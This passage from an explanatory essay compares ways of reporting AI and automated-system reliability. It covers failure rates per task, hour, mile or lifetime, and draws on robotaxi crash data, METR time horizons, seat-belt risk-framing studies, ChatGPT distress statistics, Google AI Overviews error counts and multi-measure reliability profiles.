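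Engineers have also dealt with equipment that breaks unnoticed while it waits to be needed. An agent that watches for server faults might stop working, without alerting anyone, about once in 1,000 hours. If its owner checks on it once a week, it will be down about 8% of the time and miss about that share of faults. With a daily check, it would miss about 1.2%. As long as the result is small, the owner can estimate this share by multiplying the hourly rate by half the time between checks. The owner cares about the chance of a missed fault, but the developer can publish only the hourly rate without knowing how often the owner will check.

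### Robotaxis and the drivers they are compared with

Robotaxi companies count crashes per mile. Miles suit cars better than they suit aircraft, because a car can crash anywhere along its route. Miles are also what the passenger is paying for, and a company can't improve a per-mile rate just by driving more slowly and adding hours.

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (*Fortune*, November 2026) reports Waymo's finding that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, gives the difference as 841 crashes but cautions that the result depends on the method. Together the figures imply that Waymo had about 185 injury crashes, or 0.7 per million miles, where human drivers would have had about 1,026,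 or 3.8 per million miles.

The size of Waymo's advantage over human drivers depends on which crashes are counted. Waymo's own figure is 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). A separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund, found a 68% reduction. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's rate amounts to only about 64 crashes, so chance alone could put the true reduction anywhere from about 60% to 76%. The reduction may also vary by place, as Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) describes Austin as an exception.

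Much of the dispute is about the human benchmark. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration counted about 1.7 million injury crashes in the US in 2023, over about 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or roughly 0.5 per million miles. Waymo's 0.7 would look slightly worse, but the comparison would be unfair to Waymo for three reasons. Most crashes involve at least two vehicles, so the human rate per vehicle is nearly twice as high. The federal count includes only crashes that police recorded, so it misses many minor injuries. And Americans do much of their driving on freeways and quiet roads, where they have fewer injury crashes per mile than on the city streets where robotaxis mostly work. Still, the human benchmark in Waymo's own analysis is seven times the federal rate, and that difference is larger than the one between Waymo and its benchmark.

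There is no single correct benchmark for human driving. The average for human drivers includes drunk and exhausted ones. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a taxi would want to know how professional drivers do on the same streets, while a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis might reasonably use the average for everybody who drives there now. Hughes (2026) notes in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human crashes.

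Measuring the rate of a rare event takes far more miles than measuring the rate of a common one. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Waymo has only just driven that far, so we can learn a good deal from its record about injury crashes but very little about deaths.

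Office work has no obvious equivalent of a mile, so AI developers who want to report failures per unit of work, as robotaxi companies do, usually measure that work in hours.

### Whose hour?

An hour could mean an hour of the machine's running time, an hour of the user's working day, or the amount of work a skilled person does in an hour. These definitions give very different rates for the office agent. Its user has an eight-hour day, and we assume a skilled clerk would need 15 minutes for each of its tasks. The last column shows the rates if the developer makes the agent twice as fast, so that each task takes 3 minutes instead of 6.

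| Failures counted per | Original speed | Twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 1 in 500 | 1 in 500 |
| Hour of the agent's running | 1 in 50 | 1 in 25 |
| Hour of the user's working day | 1 in 800 | 1 in 800 |
| Hour of work for a skilled clerk | 1 in 125 | 1 in 125 |

The faster agent fails twice as often per hour of running, but its user still sees 2.5 failures a year and waits half as long for results. Rates per machine hour make an agent look less reliable whenever it gets faster, as they did for GPT-6 Astra.

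Failures per hour of the user's time has a different weakness: it depends on how much work the user hands over. The rate doubles to 1 in 400 working hours if the user gives the faster agent ten tasks a day because of its speed, or runs two copies side by side. This rate helps users plan how much time to set aside for repairs, but a developer can't measure it in advance for everyone.

The skilled person's hour avoids both problems. It stays the same when the agent speeds up or the user gets busier. Unlike a plain rate per task, it also accounts for the size of the job, but it is hard to measure.

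### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made an hour of skilled human work the most widely quoted unit for agents. An agent's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that METR predicts the agent will complete half the time. METR estimates it by running the agent on many tasks, mostly in software, and fitting a curve of the agent's chance of success against human time. A time horizon therefore reports the amount of work at a fixed chance of failure, whereas a failure rate reports how often the agent fails in a fixed amount of work.

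The best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of data and answers to common questions, explains that a time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can work by itself. A horizon of 27 hours therefore does not mean that a user can leave an agent alone until tomorrow. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 27-hour task might take an agent only part of a day. The hours also do not add up as miles do. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times,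 not as a thousand-hour task, so nobody can turn a horizon into a yearly number of failures by multiplying.

The human times are also rough. METR hires skilled professionals who have never seen the project before, so its two-hour task is closer to two hours for a new hire than for someone who knows the code. In an earlier set of tasks, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons under different assumptions about human times. The trend is much more reliable than any single horizon, because the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

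An extra hour of human work doesn't always make a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared how long 228 tasks take humans with how difficult they are for 26 AIs, and found that difficulty barely increased between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

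The largest doubt is whether these horizons apply to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with data from OpenAI's and Google's internal use of AI. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. Naam inferred the METR-style figures from a general capability index, so the exact multiples are uncertain, but the direction of the gap is believable. OpenAI's 46% success rate on research tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of around two or three hours for that work. METR also acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that agents do worse on messier ones.

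### The half-life model

Few users would hand over a job with a 50% chance of failure. Converting METR's figure into a more useful one requires an assumption about how the risk of failure is spread over a task. The simplest assumption is a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far, never changes. Users make the same assumption about a rate per hour or per mile when they treat every hour or mile as equally risky.

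In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an AI agent has roughly the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. If so, its success rate decays with task length like a radioactive element, and its 50% time horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

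If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is 0.5^(t/T). The longest task with a chance of success p is T × ln(p)/ln(0.5). For an agent with a 27-hour horizon, this gives:

| Chance of success required | Share of the 50% horizon | Longest task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 27 hours |
| 80% | 0.32 | 8.7 hours |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 23 minutes |

A user who can tolerate one failure in a hundred could give this agent tasks only about a seventieth as long as the headline figure. The model also predicts that the 99% horizon will reach any given length about six doublings after the 50% horizon does. When Ord wrote, horizons were doubling every seven months, so that user would have waited about four years. At the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, the wait would be under two years.

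Ord's evidence was that a curve with one adjustable number fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve with two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which the one-number curve predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR had measured 15. But people didn't fit the pattern. They succeeded on about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half. If their hazard were steady, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%.

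In February 2026 Ord dropped the assumption of a steady hazard, after a new analysis of METR's data used the Weibull curve, which adds a number k for how the hazard changes. The hazard falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, stays steady if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that k was below 1 for every model, at around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. This makes a large difference at high success rates. With a k of 0.6, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would reach 99% success only on tasks of about 84 seconds, compared with 23 minutes under a steady hazard.

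METR's curve fits the data slightly better still, and Ord notes that it puts the 99% horizon about 20 times as high as the Weibull does. The data don't show which is right, because most of them fall in the middle, where the two curves are nearly the same. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. METR doesn't publish them because it would need many more very short tasks to estimate them. The unit is therefore currently least useful at high success rates, which users are most likely to want.

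### Tasks that differ from one another

A curve of this kind can fall even if agents don't get safer as they work. For example, an agent might have a steady hazard on every task, but a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and ten hours on the rest. It would succeed on 72% of one-hour tasks and 25% of ten-hour tasks. Someone who assumed a single steady hazard would use the one-hour result to predict only 4% success at ten hours. The hazard appears to fall with task length only because nearly all of the successes at ten hours come from the easier kind of task.

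METR's results contain a mixture like this. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. On a given task of that length, the agent will probably succeed or fail consistently rather than succeed about half the time, so trying again after a failure often won't help.

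Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's usual curve can't show whether the hazard falls, stays steady or rises within each task. If the curve is shallow enough, any of the three could have produced it, depending on how much tasks differ. Running the same task several times helps, because agreement between the runs shows how much of the variation comes from the task itself. When Zhao reanalysed METR's data in this way, no model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. For all five leading models in the older data, the estimates pointed to a rising one. In the newer data, the same was true of nine of the ten leading models in the main analysis, but of none when Zhao used only the tasks that people had been timed on.

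Even this assumes that the early steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. Zhao went on to test this assumption by giving a small open model, Qwen3-8B, chains of simple arithmetic in which every step could be checked. When the chain had 24 steps, the model got all of them right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps began a chain of 48, it got them right in 573. On a second model, gpt-oss-20b, with chains of 48 and 96 steps, the drop was twice as large, at about 32 percentage points. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seem to have been the biggest single cause on both models.

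These were small models doing arithmetic, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents doing office work. But if agents behave similarly, the hourly failure rate measured on one-hour jobs will be too low for ten-hour jobs. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of the long chain as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate fell back to about the level of a short task. Splitting a long job into two tasks and checking the result in between may therefore reduce errors in the second half as well as catch those from the first.

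### Users who differ from one another

Differences between users can make a failure rate just as misleading. If the office agent fails only with one unusual accounting system, the 10% of users who have that system could face a failure rate of 2% per task while the average across all users stays at 1 in 500. About 10% of users would then see at least one failure in a year, averaging 25 each, whereas 92% would see at least one if everyone faced the same risk.

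The published rate is then ten times too low for users with the unusual system, who should check much more, and too high for the others, who are wasting their time if they check at all. Changing the unit would not fix this, because 1 in 50 hours is the same average in another unit. The developer would have to publish separate rates for the two kinds of user, or tell users which accounting system causes the failures.

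Users can estimate their own failure rate from their records. A user who has given this agent 100 tasks without a failure has only about a 1.5% chance of being in the unlucky group, and should expect about 1 failure in 3,400 tasks. A user who has seen one failure should expect 1 in 50. Real differences between users will rarely be this sharp, but when they are large, a month of experience can predict a user's failure rate better than the published average.

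### Failures that come together

The calculation is also wrong when failures are linked. If the office agent's failures come five in a row, for example because an expenses form was redesigned, its 2.5 failures a year average out to one burst every two years. The chance of at least one failure in a year is then 39%, not 92%. One mistake also gives the user a very good reason to check the next task more closely, which it would not if failures were independent.

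Links between failures matter most when one system backs up another. If two aircraft computers each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. If 1% of failures hit both computers at once, that becomes once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often. Engineers therefore work hard to keep backups separate, sometimes using different hardware and different programming teams.

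People who use one AI to check another often multiply the two failure rates. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, which makes this calculation wrong. Suppose the office agent gets 1 task in 500 wrong, and a second agent checks its work and misses one mistake in ten. If the two agents failed independently, the pair would let through 1 bad task in 5,000. If the checker missed half of the mistakes because it has the same weaknesses as the office agent, and a tenth of the others, the pair would let through about 1 in 900.

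### Systems that change under the user

Aircraft parts stay the same for years, so engineers can add up the hours from a whole fleet. AI models change much faster. The system card for GPT-6 Astra came out two months after the one for GPT-5.6. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence about reliability expires when the model, its tools or the documents it draws on change, and that developers should then retest whatever the change affects.

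An average over a long period can hide such a change. If the office agent failed 1 task in 1,000 for nine months, and an update then raised that to 1 in 200 for the last three, its rate for the year would be 1 in 500. That figure would be correct for the year, but a user who read it in December would be facing failures two and a half times as often. Waymo's 271 million miles have a similar limitation, because they cover several years in which the software changed and the service areas expanded.

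A user could not easily detect the change alone. A person would need to see about 1,500 tasks without a failure to be 95% confident that the agent fails at most 1 task in 500, which would take 300 days at five tasks a day. The developer, with thousands of users, could collect that many results in an afternoon. Publishing the model's version and the measurement dates with the failure rate would at least let users see whether the rate describes the system they are using.

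## The case for failures over a lifetime of use or across all users

Some risks are too small to notice in a single use but add up over thousands of uses. People who favour long-run figures argue that users take precautions against such risks only when they see the total. The total can cover one person's years of use, or everyone who uses a system in an hour, a week or a year.

### Seat belts over 40,000 trips

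The best-known version of this argument is about seat belts. In the 1970s few Americans wore them, although most knew that they worked and expensive advertising campaigns had urged drivers to use them. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, the psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978) suggested that drivers were thinking about one trip at a time. They used national figures on travel and accidents to estimate the risk of a single trip, then calculated the cumulative risk for somebody who makes 800 trips a year for 50 years.

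| Outcome | One trip | 40,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal accident | 1 in 3.5 million | about 1% |
| At least one disabling injury | 1 in 100,000 | about 33% |

The psychologists thought experience teaches drivers to leave the belt off. Each trip without a crash rewards drivers who skipped the belt, while those who wore it put up with the discomfort for no benefit. People also can't worry about everything, so they ignore the least likely dangers, even very bad ones. In an earlier experiment by the same group, people managed an imaginary farm and could insure it against five hazards. The average loss from each hazard was the same, about $495, and each policy cost $500. Yet 73% of players insured against a 1 in 4 chance of losing $1,980, and only 33% insured against a 1 in 500 chance of losing $247,500, enough to lose the farm. If people respond mainly to probability, gruesome films about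 crashes won't persuade them to wear belts. Stating the risk over a longer period might, because the probability would be larger.

To test this, the psychologists recruited 79 people, mostly students, through an advertisement in the University of Oregon newspaper. They gave 41 of them the single-trip figures and the rest the lifetime figures. Four of the 41 (10%) thought the single-trip figures would change their use of seat belts, while 39% of the lifetime group expected to wear belts more often. In the single-trip group, 54% supported a law requiring seat belts or air bags, compared with 78% in the lifetime group.

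However, the study varied the argument as well as the unit. The single-trip group read that seat belts were "just not necessary" because the risk was so small, and the lifetime group read that they were "quite important" because it was so high. Everyone later saw both sets of figures, and 80% found the lifetime version more convincing, but they were again comparing an argument for belts with an argument against them. To separate the two influences, the psychologists would have needed groups who saw the figures without any argument. Experiments that change only the time frame appear later, under the question of whether the unit alone changes how large a risk seems.

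The groups were also small enough that, from chance alone, the true difference in support for the law could be anywhere from about 4 to 44 percentage points. Participants predicted their own behaviour minutes after reading the figures, and Slovic and colleagues doubted that the new attitudes would last through a long run of safe trips.

### The follow-up with a hidden observer

The US government then paid for a larger test. In *Development and Test of a Motivational Approach and Materials*, Schwalm and Slovic (1982) randomly assigned 285 people aged 18 to 23 to eight groups. Four groups saw or heard versions of an announcement telling drivers that they would make more than 45,000 trips in a lifetime and that one in three drivers would suffer a serious injury. The fifth group got all four versions, then phoned in 16 times over the next month to hear the message again, earning $2 a call. The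 sixth group watched crash survivors praise seat belts, the seventh watched a film about drunk driving, and the eighth got no message.

The announcement overstated the 1978 figure by calling the injuries serious. The one-in-three chance was for injuries that disabled someone beyond the day of the accident, which could include a bad sprain.

A month later, the participants reported how often they wore belts.

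| Group | Share reporting more frequent belt use |
|---|---|
| Lifetime-risk announcement (four groups) | 17% |
| Lifetime-risk announcement, repeated for a month | 31% |
| Crash survivors | 9% |
| Drunk driving | 14% |
| No message | 6% |

Some attitudes also improved, most consistently in the group that kept phoning in. But the lifetime announcement did little better than a film with no mention of seat belts, and no message consistently raised support for belt laws.

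Schwalm and Slovic also measured belt use. An observer posing as a parking attendant noted who was wearing a belt as participants arrived at and left both sessions. Belt use rose from 14.4% at the first observation to 28.5% at the last, but this can't be credited to the lifetime figures, because the largest rise, from 5.9% to 30.3%, was in the group that got no message. Participants may have realised that the attendant was watching them, or the questionnaire, which asked all eight groups about the chances of a crash, may itself have acted as a message.

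After a month, 87% of participants in the four announcement groups recalled that one person in three would be injured, but their belt use had not risen noticeably more than that of people who had never heard the figure. A developer therefore can't conclude that a failure rate has changed how users rely on a system just because they remember it.

In *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985) cited the 1982 experiment as suggesting that messages about lifetime risk can increase actual seat belt use, a claim the experiment doesn't support. The psychologists may well have been right about why people ignore small risks, but these two studies are weak evidence that a lifetime figure changes what people do.

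### Precautions that people take once

A better argument for long-run figures is that people make some decisions for the long run. If they repeat a precaution at every use, however, the period doesn't affect whether it is worthwhile. Suppose that buckling a seat belt takes five seconds, that belts halve the risk of death, and that a fatal crash shortens a life by 40 years. On the 1978 figures, buckling up adds about three minutes of life expectancy per trip, or 36 times as long as it takes. Over 40,000 trips, it adds about 2,000 hours and takes 56 hours, so the ratio is the same. The students who saw lifetime figures were told the total risk but not the 56 hours of buckling up.

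A precaution that people take only once is different, because it takes the same effort however long they use the system. Suppose that in ten years and 12,500 tasks, the office agent from the earlier examples deletes one folder that takes 40 hours to rebuild. That averages under 12 seconds a task. If setting up automatic backups takes an hour, a user thinking about the next task would never bother. But over ten years, that hour saves 40 hours of rebuilding, and even over one year it saves an average of 4. The same reasoning applies to buying insurance or deciding whether an agent should have access to a bank account.

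This argument is strongest for failures that are rare and severe. Drivers can ignore a 1 in 3.5 million chance of death because most of them will never experience it. A person who uses an assistant that gets 1 answer in 10 wrong will encounter errors within days, and doesn't need a lifetime total to take them seriously. That person may not notice the errors, but reporting failures over a longer period wouldn't help with that.

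### Drivers and officials

Drivers and safety officials can disagree about the same risk, each "with some justice", as Slovic and colleagues put it in 1978. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated that seat belts could have prevented 12,000 or more deaths in 1979. A survey ten years earlier had put car travel at about 163 billion trips a year, counting each person's trip separately. At that volume, belts would have saved roughly one life per 14 million trips. A driver may consider that chance too small to matter, but an official responsible for all the trips has to take the total number of deaths seriously.

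OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how often ChatGPT users showed signs of serious distress, both as a share of weekly users and as a share of messages. The news site The Decoder converted the shares of users into numbers of people, based on roughly 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
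|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

One message in 10,000 sounds negligible, but 560,000 people sounds like a public health emergency. The share of users is three to seven times the share of messages because most people send many messages a week, and even those in distress send plenty of ordinary ones. The two suicide figures also differ slightly in scope, since the share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

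These figures measure users' distress, not ChatGPT's failure rate, so they show how often a bad answer could do serious harm. OpenAI estimated that an update had reduced undesirable responses in these areas by 65% to 80%, but it did not publish how often they still occurred in ordinary use. If ChatGPT mishandled the conversations of 1 in 100 of the people showing suicidal signs, that would be 12,000 people a week. Most users would have no reason to think about that total before sending their next message, but it is the figure that matters to a company deciding how many clinicians to consult. OpenAI consulted more than 170.

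Reporting failures as a share of messages can also miss some of the danger. OpenAI noted in May 2026 that some risks become clear only over time, because the signs are subtle and spread across several messages. Someone who judged each message separately might find nothing wrong with any of them. A count of people or whole conversations is more likely to include such cases.

Weekly figures don't show how many people are affected over a year. If a different 0.15% of users showed suicidal signs each week, about 7.5% of users, or 60 million people, would show them at some point in the year. If the same people showed them every week, the yearly total would still be 1.2 million. The true number is presumably in between, but the weekly share alone isn't enough to narrow the range.

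Multiplying a small share by 800 million also multiplies any mistake in it. OpenAI warns that to find most of the rare cases, it has to accept some false alarms. If its detection system wrongly flagged 1 in 2,000 ordinary users and nobody corrected for this, it would produce 400,000 false cases a week. That is only 0.05% of users, but it would be most of the 560,000 people in the first row. The three rows also overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

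### Errors per hour in Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the AI-written answers that appear above many Google search results. In April 2026 the New York Times published an analysis of them by Oumi, an AI start-up. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint, reports that Oumi found 85% of the answers accurate in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google upgraded the underlying model. It also reports the errors as tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Data scientist David Bader told Ortiz (*Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, 2026) that people should worry about the scale, not the accuracy rate.

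Google handles over 5 trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour. The number of errors depends on how many of those searches produce an AI Overview and how many overviews are wrong. TechSpot reported more than 57 million errors an hour, which is what a 10% error rate would produce if every search had an overview. Chandler (2026), in *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, assumed that half of searches have one and estimated 225 billion errors a year, or about 26 million an hour.

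| Share of searches with an overview | Overviews that are wrong | Errors per hour |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 57 million |
| All | 9% | 51 million |
| Half | 9% | 26 million |
| Half | 6% | 17 million |
| One in five | 9% | 10 million |

The phrase "tens of millions" is reasonable under these assumptions. The error rate is a bigger problem, because it comes from unusually hard questions. Oumi used SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) explains that these questions were deliberately collected to be difficult for GPT-4. Many people use Google to find a shop's website or tomorrow's weather. A Google spokesperson objected that the test doesn't reflect real searches, and Maarten Sap, who studies language processing at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that this objection was "somewhat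 valid". Multiplying an error rate on hard trivia by the number of ordinary searches therefore probably overestimates how many errors people actually saw.

The evidence behind the 91% is also weaker than the article suggests. Oumi's Webb (2026) explains in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* that the figure is based on 1,609 of the 4,326 test questions, those for which Oumi could collect both an overview and its sources. On the 158 questions Oumi could compare across both rounds, the error rate fell from 11% to 6%. With so few questions, chance alone could put the later rate anywhere from about 3% to 11%.

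Changing the definition of an error affects the hourly count more than any assumption in the table. Oumi counted an overview as correct if it answered the question, whatever else it contained. Only 39% of overviews were both correct and fully supported by the pages they cited. If the other 61% counted as failures, and half of searches had an overview, there would be about 174 million failures an hour. The hourly count also gives every error the same weight. One mistake in the article was an opening date for the Bob Marley Museum that was off by a year, whereas Sap worries about people getting wrong answers to questions about their health.

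A count of errors also needs a point of comparison, which for the seat belt figures was the number of deaths that belts could prevent. The Decoder points out that Oumi did not test whether people would have got better answers from ordinary search results. If those results misled people 12% of the time, overviews with a 9% error rate would prevent nearly 9 million errors an hour.

Dividing the total by the number of users gives a figure that is easier for an individual to use. Google reported two billion monthly users of AI Overviews in July 2025, so Chandler's 225 billion errors a year come to about two wrong answers per person per week. Any doubts about the total also apply to this estimate, but two wrong answers a week is easier to picture than 26 million an hour. It may also be harder to dismiss than an error rate of 9%. Olivier Toubia, a business professor at Columbia University, told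 Ortiz that people tend to assume their own question will be among the 90% that the system gets right. Consistent with this, Chandler cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which people who saw an AI summary clicked on a link inside it in only 1% of visits. Few can have used those links to check the summary, though many may have had no need to check it.

### Who chooses the period?

Critics of long-run figures object that anyone who wants to alarm people can choose a longer period. Slovic and colleagues suggested in 1985 that insurers could describe a 1% yearly chance of a flood as a 22% chance over 25 years. The same risk is 0.08% over a month and 63% over a century. The seat belt figures covered 50 years and assumed that driving would stay as dangerous as it was in the 1970s, although deaths per mile had been falling steadily.

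Totals across all users have a similar weakness, because they grow with a product's popularity. If Google's traffic doubled, its errors per hour would double without any answer getting worse. A rival with ten times the error rate but a hundredth of the traffic would make a tenth as many errors per hour, so anyone who chose a search engine by that count would pick the much less accurate one.

A long-run total also doesn't help with the next use. Someone about to ask about a drug dose learns no more about that answer from 26 million errors an hour than from the 9% error rate. If the total frightens people, it can make their decisions worse. A user who heard that the office agent would fail 25 times in ten years might start checking every task, which takes far more time than it saves.

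Supporters reply that companies choose single-use figures just as freely. In 2024, after AI Overviews produced some embarrassing answers, Google's *AI Overviews* post reported content policy violations on fewer than 1 in every 7 million unique queries. The figure covered harmful or obscene content, not factual mistakes. Google also seems to have counted a bad answer to a popular question only once, however many people saw it, because it counted unique queries. If the rate applied to every overview, it would allow nearly 1,000 violations a day at the volume Chandler assumed. Slovic and colleagues accepted in 1985 that people who choose how to present a risk have considerable power to manipulate how others see it. This applies to figures for one trip or one query as much as to figures for 50 years.

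Since no unit is neutral, this reply deals with the charge of manipulation, but a lifetime total is still a poor guide to the next answer. A long period is easiest to defend when it matches a decision someone is making. A household with a 25-year mortgage has good reason to consider the risk of flooding over 25 years, as does a business signing a one-year contract for an agent to consider a year of tasks. Ten years is hard to justify for an AI system, because the model will change long before then. Such sums also mislead when some users face much higher risks than others, as the discussion of hourly rates showed. Totals across all users suit the provider, which has to decide which failures to fix first. A fault that endangers lives in 1 conversation in a million may deserve more engineers than one that misspells a name in 1 in 1,000.

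## The case for several figures or none

Each unit considered so far suits a particular decision, but all of them reduce a system's reliability to one average. Some researchers think people cannot judge how far to rely on an AI system from any single rate. One proposal is to publish a profile of several measures. Another is for the system to attach a confidence figure to each answer. A third is to describe where the system tends to go wrong in words instead of numbers.

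### A profile of twelve measures

An ordinary failure rate depends on an agreed definition of failure, a known mix of tasks and stable working conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that none of these yet holds for AI agents. It proposes a profile of twelve measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1, based on four concerns that recur in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries.

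| Dimension | Question | What the testers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Results; types of action; order of actions; cost and time |
| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change? | Success with faulty tools, altered data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it will fail? | Match between confidence and success; ability to tell successes from failures; a score combining the two |
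| Safety | How much harm does it do? | How often it keeps to the rules; how serious its violations are |

Consistency is the clearest example of what an average leaves out. Suppose two agents each complete 90% of their tasks, but one always fails the same tenth and the other fails a random tenth each time. To measure consistency, testers run every task several times and record p, the share of runs that succeed. The score for a task is (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks.

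For the steady agent, p is 1 on most tasks and 0 on the rest. Both values give a score of 1, so its overall score is 1. For the erratic agent, p is 0.9 on every task in the long run, which gives a score of 0.8², or 0.64. Rabanser and colleagues used five runs per task, which would raise the erratic agent's expected score to about 0.71, because it would pass all five runs on 59% of tasks and look perfectly consistent on those.

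A user can learn which tasks not to give an agent that fails on the same ones every time, but would have to check everything done by an agent that fails unpredictably. However, an agent that fails every task also gets a perfect consistency score, so the score is only useful alongside a success rate.

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall score but report safety separately, because an average can hide rare disasters. Suppose an agent scores 0.80 on each of those three dimensions and does catastrophic harm on 1% of its tasks. Its safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and the average severity, or 0.99. Including safety in the average would raise the agent's overall score from 0.80 to 0.85.

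Reporting the safety score separately only partly solves the problem. An agent that commits a minor violation, with a severity of 0.25, on 4% of its tasks would also score 0.99. To tell the two agents apart, a buyer needs to know how often each one breaks the rules and how much harm it does when it breaks them.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, and τ-bench simulates customer service. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Overall reliability improved only slightly over two years, even though the models became much more accurate. Most models handled broken tools well, but many still did worse when someone reworded the instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The newest models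 in the study were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so GPT-6 Astra and other recent models may have different reliability profiles.

Barnett's objection that there is no principled way to weight different measures applies to the overall score. Rabanser and colleagues chose equal weights and advise people to look at the individual measures that matter for their purpose. But somebody comparing four products would have 48 figures to consider, twelve for each, and the researchers did not test whether the profile helps anyone choose. A person deciding whether to hand over one expense claim is unlikely to consult twelve numbers. The profile seems best suited to organisations, which could set a minimum score on each measure before letting an agent work unsupervised.

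### Succeeding on every run

A simpler way to show consistency is to report the share of tasks that an agent completes on all of k runs. *τ-bench* introduced this measure, called pass^k. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that, for independent runs, it equals the single-run success rate to the power k. The two imaginary agents compare as follows.

| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
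| Success on one run | 90% | 90% |
| Success on all 5 runs | 90% | 59% |
| Success on all 20 runs | 90% | 12% |
| Success on at least one of 20 runs | 90% | practically 100% |

Real agents fall between these extremes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) gave models 507 business tasks, such as refunding part of an order or updating an insurance claim, and ran each one 20 times.

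| Model | Success on one run | Success on all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Astra and Kimi-K3 look almost equally reliable on a single run, but Astra succeeded on every run for more than two and a half times as many tasks. Astra ranked fifth for single-run success and second for success on every run. Opus 5 succeeded 66.5% of the time overall, but it never failed on nearly half of the tasks and succeeded only about 36% of the time on the rest. If its chance of success had been 66.5% on every task, it would have completed practically none of them 20 times in a row.

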